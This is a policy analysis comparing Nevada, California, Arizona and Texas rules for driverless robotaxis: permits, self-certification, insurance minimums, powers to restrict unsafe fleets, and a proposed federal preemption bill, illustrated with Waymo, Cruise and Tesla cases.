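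In practice, the Authority could do what California did with Cruise and ask Waymo for a voluntary restriction, threatening a suspension if it refused. Waymo's pause outside California suggests it might well agree. But Waymo could end a voluntary pause whenever it thought its software was ready, as it did in July.

### Whether closer control is worth the delay

The freeway incidents are the best evidence for California's approach. Waymo had more driverless experience than any other American company and a strong safety record, but it mistakenly believed it had fixed its construction zone problem. A state that relies on self-certification has little protection against an honest mistake like this.

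Companies might also withhold information. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the Assembly's briefing, Cruise was accused of showing officials video of the crash but pausing it before the dragging. The California DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits, and the company never got them back.

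The briefing also argues that oversight builds public trust. It cites a 2026 poll in which 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which conducted the poll, campaigns for such requirements, so the second figure deserves some caution.

The main argument against California's approach is that if robotaxis are safer than human drivers, delaying them can lead to more deaths. By Waymo's figures from other cities, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If each car drove 150 miles a day, a month's delay would mean about 0.7 additional injury crashes for a fleet of 50 cars and about 14 for a fleet of 1,000. These estimates assume that every Waymo mile replaces a mile driven by an average human, which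 overstates the benefit because Waymo's cars also drive empty and attract new trips.

The freeway restriction also has drawbacks. Some trips take longer on surface streets, which have more pedestrians, and some passengers will switch to a human driver who can take the freeway.

California has sometimes been slow to restore a permit. In October 2021, a test car from Pony.ai, another developer, hit a road divider and a sign, and the DMV quickly revoked the company's permit. Federal investigators traced the crash to a rare software error, which Pony.ai had fixed immediately. California still didn't let the company resume testing until late 2022, and then only with a safety driver. Pony.ai later moved its operations out of the state.

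But there is little evidence that California's rules have kept robotaxis away. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Jeff Farrah, chief executive of the industry's main trade association, also welcomed the 2026 rules, saying they gave companies "a clear, workable path to test and deploy", according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Farrah represents companies that have to work with the California DMV, so he had some reason to avoid criticizing its rules.

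The 266 days between the two San Diego approvals are harder to defend, because the Commission could have considered its own questions about passengers while the California DMV reviewed the driving system.

Most of the possible delay comes from the permits a company needs before it can launch. The freeway order relied on a different power, to restrict cars already in service, which Nevada could adopt without California's permits. With only that power in place, Waymo could still have launched in Las Vegas on September 14, and the Nevada DMV would be able to keep Waymo's cars off Interstate 15 until the company showed that they could recognize a closed lane.

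## How Arizona's and Texas's rules differ, with the four states side by side

Arizona and Texas let a company certify its own cars, as Nevada does, and neither requires a new company to get a series of permits, as California does. Unlike Nevada, both have a procedure for restricting driverless cars that endanger the public. The procedure is slow in both states, and a company can usually stop it by certifying that it has fixed the problem.

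### Arizona's orders of 2015 and 2018

Governor Doug Ducey opened Arizona's roads to self-driving cars without waiting for the legislature. His Executive Order 2015-09 set requirements for developing and testing the technology, according to the Goldwater Institute, a Phoenix think tank that favors light regulation.

In March 2018, Ducey issued another order, which allowed cars on public roads with nobody behind the wheel as long as they followed traffic law. More than 600 self-driving cars were already on the state's roads, and Waymo was testing in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler. A news report copied in techyes' *Arizona self driving car governor executive order* said the order made official "what many already assumed". That May, the state's Department of Public Safety issued a protocol for police and other first responders dealing with the cars.

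A later governor could have withdrawn these orders. The Arizona Legislature gave companies a firmer legal basis with an act that Ducey signed on March 24, 2021.

### What Waymo has to file in Phoenix

To run cars in Phoenix with nobody inside, Waymo has to submit two documents. The first is a plan that tells police and other first responders how to interact with the cars, and it must cover everything in the 2018 protocol. The second is a written statement to the Arizona Department of Transportation. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, the company acknowledges in the statement that:

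- The car's driving system complies with federal law and the car has any federal certification label it needs.
- If the system fails, the car "will achieve a minimal risk condition".
- The car is capable of obeying traffic law, and the company may receive a ticket if it doesn't.
- The car meets the state's title, registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

No agency has to approve either document. If a company doesn't submit them, the transportation department can immediately order its cars off the road, but only until the company submits them.

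Arizona requires less paperwork than Nevada, but its statement covers more. A company must certify that its cars can obey traffic law, and this clearly includes empty cars, which Nevada's rule may not cover. The company must also promise that a car that fails will reach a safe state, while Nevada requires only that the car be able to. If a Waymo's driving system failed in Phoenix and the car kept rolling through an intersection, that single event would contradict Waymo's statement.

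Ticketing is also simpler in Arizona, because a Phoenix officer who sees an empty Waymo run a red light can cite the company that submitted the statement, without working out who "caused" the driving system to engage.

The police plan is useful mainly after something has gone wrong. In *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, Christiansen (2026) reported that a Waymo in Phoenix crossed crime scene tape into a blocked intersection on the night of November 20, 2026, and that the company's support staff guided it out remotely. A good plan tells officers whom to call, but it doesn't help the car recognize the tape. The statute also sets no deadline for answering the call. The Department of Public Safety could try to add one to its protocol, after giving the companies a chance to comment, but the 2021 act bars procedures that are "unreasonable or unduly burdensome".

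### Paid rides, insurance and local rules in Arizona

Arizona has no separate permit for robotaxi companies. The 2021 act lets them operate under the state's ride-hailing rules, except those that make sense only for a human driver. Waymo therefore needs a ride-hailing permit, which is valid for three years, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Transportation Network Companies (TNC)* page, and costs $1,000, according to another of the department's pages. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9552. Transportation network companies*, the department "shall issue" the permit to any applicant that meets the requirements. None of these rules limits the number of cars.

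Arizona's required insurance depends on what the car is doing. The Arizona Legislature's *28-4038. Transportation network services* sets a minimum of $1 million per incident when a passenger is in the car and $250,000 during the rest of the service, such as the drive to pick someone up. While the car waits for a request, the minimum drops to $25,000 for one person's injuries, $50,000 for all injuries and $20,000 for property damage.

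The section is written for cars with drivers, so it isn't certain to apply to an empty Waymo. But it places the duty on the driver, the company "or both", and without a human driver, only the company is left to buy the policy. If that reading is right, the required insurance for a pedestrian hit by a Waymo on its way to a customer is $250,000 in Phoenix and $1.5 million in Las Vegas.

Arizona's cities and counties have even less power than Nevada's. They can't impose any tax, fee or "other requirement" on driverless cars or the companies that operate them, under a section now numbered 28-9706, which Counsel Stack's *Autonomous vehicles; fees prohibited; exceptions; enforcement* (2026) reproduces. The only exceptions are for airports, which may choose where the cars wait and pick people up and may charge reasonable fees in line with those for similar services. Clark County could probably limit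 how many Waymos enter Harry Reid airport at once, but Phoenix would have trouble defending the same limit at its own airport.

Two recent attempts to tighten Arizona's law failed. Senate Bill 1466, proposed in 2025, would have barred paid driverless rides. Senate Bill 1417, a bill on driverless safety and data introduced in January 2026, would have rewritten the section on the police protocol and added rulemaking to it (Arizona Legislature, *autonomous vehicles; safety; data*). The Senate gave the bill its second reading on January 28 (FastDemocracy, *autonomous vehicles; safety; data*, 2026), and it apparently got no further before the session ended on June 13 (Sievers, *Hobbs signs final batch of bills for the 2026 session*, 2026). The current section on the protocol still has the 2021 wording (Arizona Legislature, *28-9703*).

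### Texas before 2026

Texas required even less at first. Under Senate Bill 2205, which the legislature passed in 2017, a car could drive itself with nobody inside if it could obey traffic law, complied with federal law, and had a recording device, registration, and insurance. The company needed no state permit for the driving system and didn't have to declare that it had met these conditions.

The law also took away local authority over the cars, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page. Richard Mendoza, Austin's interim transportation director, wrote in a September 2023 memo that "cities in Texas cannot regulate autonomous vehicles," as quoted in The Texas Tribune (2023). Collin Moffett, a transportation planner for the Dallas area, told the newspaper that different rules in every city could create serious obstacles for the industry.

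In 2025 the legislature replaced most of this system with Senate Bill 2807 (SB 2807). According to the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the bill passed the Senate 30 to 1 and the House 96 to 42. The House vote was a few short of the two-thirds majority needed for the act to take effect immediately, so it took effect on September 1, 2025. But companies didn't need the new state authorization until May 28, 2026, 90 days after the agencies' rules took effect.

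Waymo began inviting riders in Houston during this gap, in February 2026, three months before it needed the authorization. SB 2807 delayed the rules on the cars but not those on ride-hailing, so Waymo already needed a ride-hailing permit if it charged its first Houston passengers.

### What a company must certify in Texas

Since May 28, 2026, Waymo has needed authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (the Texas DMV) to carry passengers commercially without a human driver. It must provide a written statement that each of its cars:

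- is capable of obeying Texas traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- has a driving system that complies with federal law;
- can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails;
- has a Texas title and registration;
- has the insurance that the law requires for that type of vehicle and use.

Waymo must also certify that it has given the state's public safety department a plan for first responders. The plan has to explain how to reach a support specialist who is available whenever the car is operating, how to move and tow the car, and how to tell whether it is driving itself.

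The authorization is free and doesn't expire, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The department must approve an application that contains everything the rules require. Operating without authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense.

Tesla's application shows how much Texas relies on companies to classify their own cars correctly. The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) reported that Tesla certified its Texas cars as level 4 after previously classifying them as level 2. The new label may be correct, because Tesla could have changed the system's design since then. But the Texas DMV checks whether the application is complete, not whether the car can drive without a supervisor, so a wrong label might go unnoticed until a car made a dangerous mistake.

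Texas's SB 2807 is clearer than Nevada law on two points. When the driving system is on, it is the car's operator, but any ticket goes to the company that holds the authorization. After a crash, the car or "a person on behalf of" it must carry out the usual legal duties, so Waymo can't argue that they don't apply because nobody was driving.

A company that takes bookings for paid driverless rides also counts as a ride-hailing company and needs a ride-hailing permit from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. Its cars must have the same insurance as ride-hailing cars with human drivers. Chapter 1954 of the state's insurance code requires $1 million in coverage during a ride. Between rides, it requires $50,000 for one person's injuries, $100,000 for all injuries and $25,000 for property damage.

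### Who has authorization in Texas

The Texas DMV publishes the number of cars each company has listed. When the requirement took effect, Waymo had 577 and Tesla had 42, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Avride had 317, Nuro 47 and Zoox 35, according to Quartz (2026). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said the company would have 500 robotaxis in Austin alone by the end of 2025, Insurance Journal noted.

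Tesla's total then grew quickly, and by late November 2026 the register listed 1,107 of its two-seat Cybercabs, including 285 that Tesla added on a single day, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Riders had spotted only 518 of them, so the register's count of cars a company may use shouldn't be read as the number picking people up.

Tesla could expand this fast because Texas sets no fleet limit. An authorized company adds cars to its own list, and SB 2807 also exempts driverless cars from a rule that ride-hailing vehicles must have four doors. In Nevada, Tesla would need the Authority's permission to exceed 5,000 cars in its first year.

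### When Texas can restrict a company

The Texas DMV can suspend an authorization immediately if the company fails to keep its documents up to date, but it must lift the suspension once it receives the updated ones. Restricting cars because of how they drive is much harder. The department must find that a car is not in "safe operational condition" and that it endangers the public, meaning its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. Texas law defines serious bodily injury as an injury that causes death, a substantial risk of death, or lasting disfigurement or impairment.

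In March 2026 a Waymo in Houston tried to drive the wrong way in a carpool lane, and in April another Waymo drove into floodwater, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Both incidents happened before the new rules applied, but either could meet the test today, because the Texas DMV doesn't have to wait until someone is hurt. A Waymo that blocked a Houston street for an hour probably wouldn't meet it. The department has also said it is unlikely to act in cases that don't meet the test.

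On June 2, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (2026) announced a complaint process that lets anyone report a dangerous car, along with a way to check whether a company has authorization.

### A closed lane in Phoenix or Austin

Phoenix and Austin were among the five areas where Waymo drove on freeways, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). California's November order didn't apply in either city, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides there anyway. Suppose Waymo had continued those rides, and three of its cars had then driven into a closed work zone.

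In Arizona, the transportation department would start by asking Waymo for information, which it could do if it had evidence that the cars were likely "not in safe mechanical condition" and likely to endanger people. That phrase seems to include software. The same section, reproduced in Justia's *§ 28-9708* (2025), also covers how a company fixes the problem, and the 2021 act gives "adjustments made to the automated driving system" as an example. Waymo might still object that its brakes and steering worked perfectly and that a software mistake isn't a mechanical problem, which is a fair reading of the word "mechanical" alone.

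After considering Waymo's answer, the department could send a notice that it intended to suspend the cars' registrations or restrict their operation, with a deadline for Waymo to certify a fix. It could go ahead only if Waymo missed the deadline or the department found that the certification wasn't "true and accurate".

Texas has a similar procedure, and "safe operational condition" covers a software fault more comfortably. But the procedure takes time. If the Texas DMV sent its notice on November 11, gave Waymo two weeks to fix the problem and got no certification, the dates could be:

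- November 25: The department decides to bar Waymo's cars from freeways.
- December 5: Waymo asks for a review on the last day it can.
- December 15: The department upholds its decision, and the restriction takes effect.
- February 13, 2027: If Waymo has asked for a hearing and none has taken place, the restriction ends automatically.

Waymo's cars could therefore stay on the freeways for 34 days after the notice. California's restriction applied immediately.

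The more important difference is that California's DMV decides when the problem is fixed, while in Arizona and Texas Waymo's own certification is normally enough. In July, Waymo believed it had fixed its construction zone problem, and it could have certified that. Arizona or Texas could still object if it had evidence that the fix hadn't worked, but it might get that evidence only after another car drove into a work zone.

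Even so, Arizona and Texas have a defined way to restrict a fleet because of how it drives, and Nevada doesn't.

### The four states compared

The table shows the rules for a company like Waymo that carries paying passengers in cars with no human driver.

| | Nevada | California | Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the vehicle | Nevada DMV, on the company's certification | California DMV | Nobody; the company files a plan and a statement | Texas DMV, on the company's certification |
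| Who approves paid rides | The Authority | Public Utilities Commission | Department of Transportation | Department of Licensing and Regulation |
| State test or self-certification | Self-certification | Self-certification, plus state review of test mileage and safety evidence | Self-certification | Self-certification |
| Fleet limit | Yes: 1,000 for Waymo in its first year | No standard number, but permits limit models, areas and road types | None | None |
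| Required insurance | $1.5 million during a ride; from $25,000 between rides | $5 million at all times | $1 million with a passenger; $250,000 on the way to one; from $25,000 between rides | $1 million during a ride; from $50,000 between rides |
| Special crash reports to the state | Two confidential summaries in the first year | A copy of each federal report | None | None |
| Power to suspend for dangerous driving | No clear power beyond a disputed 60-day suspension | Immediate, and can cover only some roads | After notice and a chance to certify a fix | The same, if serious injury has happened or is likely |
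| Local powers | Airport access, business licenses and general traffic rules | No veto; emergency officials can clear an area | Airport fees and pickup locations | No regulation of how the cars operate |

None of the four states puts an official in the car to grade its driving, as Nevada did with Google's Prius in 2012.

### Nevada checks the business more than the driving

Nevada supervises a robotaxi company's business more closely than Arizona or Texas does. Arizona charges $1,000 for a three-year permit that covers any number of cars. Nevada charges at least $6,000 just to apply, and Waymo needs approval from the Nevada Transportation Authority to change its service area.

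Nevada has the weakest control of the four states over how the cars drive. Suppose Waymo wants to extend its service by five blocks in Las Vegas, Phoenix and Houston, and also installs software that makes its cars yield late to pedestrians. It needs permission for the extension only in Las Vegas. Arizona and Texas can start proceedings over the software if it puts people in enough danger, but no Nevada agency has a clear power to make Waymo withdraw it.

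Nevada's priorities are hard to defend. A passenger who doesn't like Waymo's fare can take a taxi, but a pedestrian can't choose which company's software is driving the car approaching the crosswalk. The best defense is that the Authority has some indirect influence over the driving because it controls the service area and operational design domain. However, companies have better grounds to challenge that control than any of the Authority's other powers.

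### When the car is empty

The states also require different amounts of insurance for people hit by an empty robotaxi. While the car is waiting for a request, the required coverage for one injured pedestrian is $25,000 in Las Vegas and probably in Phoenix, $50,000 in Houston and $5 million in San Diego. Once a customer has booked the car, Nevada requires $1.5 million, the most of the three states that rely on self-certification.

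### Whether light rules lead to more crashes

There is little sign that Arizona's light rules have led to more crashes. Archer (2026) reported a study in which robotaxis in Phoenix had the lowest crash rate among major American cities, and the gap between robotaxis and human drivers was widest there.

This is good evidence that robotaxis can have a low crash rate without California's approval process. It is weaker evidence that Arizona's rules are sufficient, because the company's care and the city's roads could explain the result, and a less careful company could file the same two documents.

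### A federal bill that could override the states

Congress could replace some of these rules with a national standard. The main proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390), would be the first federal statute devoted to autonomous vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that an industry group representing Waymo has pushed for the bill and unions have resisted it.

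The bill's last recorded step was on February 10, 2026, when a House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported concerns about the limits on state power and insufficient data, though Dingell still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law eventually.

Two larger bills have moved further without settling the question. The full committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act by 48 votes to 1, according to CongressDocket, but Holland & Knight (2026) noted in June that the bill left out any major provisions on autonomous vehicles. The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill, would override state laws that require a human driver in commercial vehicles with level 4 or 5 systems, according to Rep. Fong's office. That provision mainly concerns trucks,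 so it would do little for an ordinary robotaxi. In July, the chairman of the House transportation committee said the bill wouldn't reach the floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). Any of these bills that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

Under the SELF DRIVE Act, a manufacturer would have to prepare a federal safety case. A summary by PolicyRisk describes two main limits on the states. They couldn't enforce laws that stop a manufacturer with a federal safety case from making or selling its driving systems or vehicles, and they couldn't enforce some rules that make manufacturers report crash data. They would keep their powers over traffic, registration, inspection and insurance, and injured people could still sue. If Congress passed the bill in that form, the likely effects would be:

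- California would lose the most. Its DMV can refuse a permit after judging a company's safety evidence, which could conflict with the federal safety case. The state could also lose its crash reports. It could defend the freeway restriction as traffic regulation, but Waymo would probably challenge it.
- Nevada might lose its crash reports from manufacturers. Its insurance minimum would survive, and its permit for paid rides probably would too, because that permit regulates a passenger service and not the making or selling of cars.
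- Arizona would lose very little. It requires no special crash reports, and its power to suspend cars works through their registration.
- Texas would probably keep its authorization as long as it approved every company with a complete application. A company with a federal safety case might challenge a suspension.

Waymo sells rides rather than cars, so states could argue that a rule barring them from blocking sales doesn't protect its service. Whether that argument succeeds would depend largely on the rule's final wording.

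For Las Vegas, the bill could add more than it removed, because neither Nevada agency requires a safety case. But the limits on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, while federal regulators would still have to write the new safety standard, so the states could lose crash data before they had anything to replace it.
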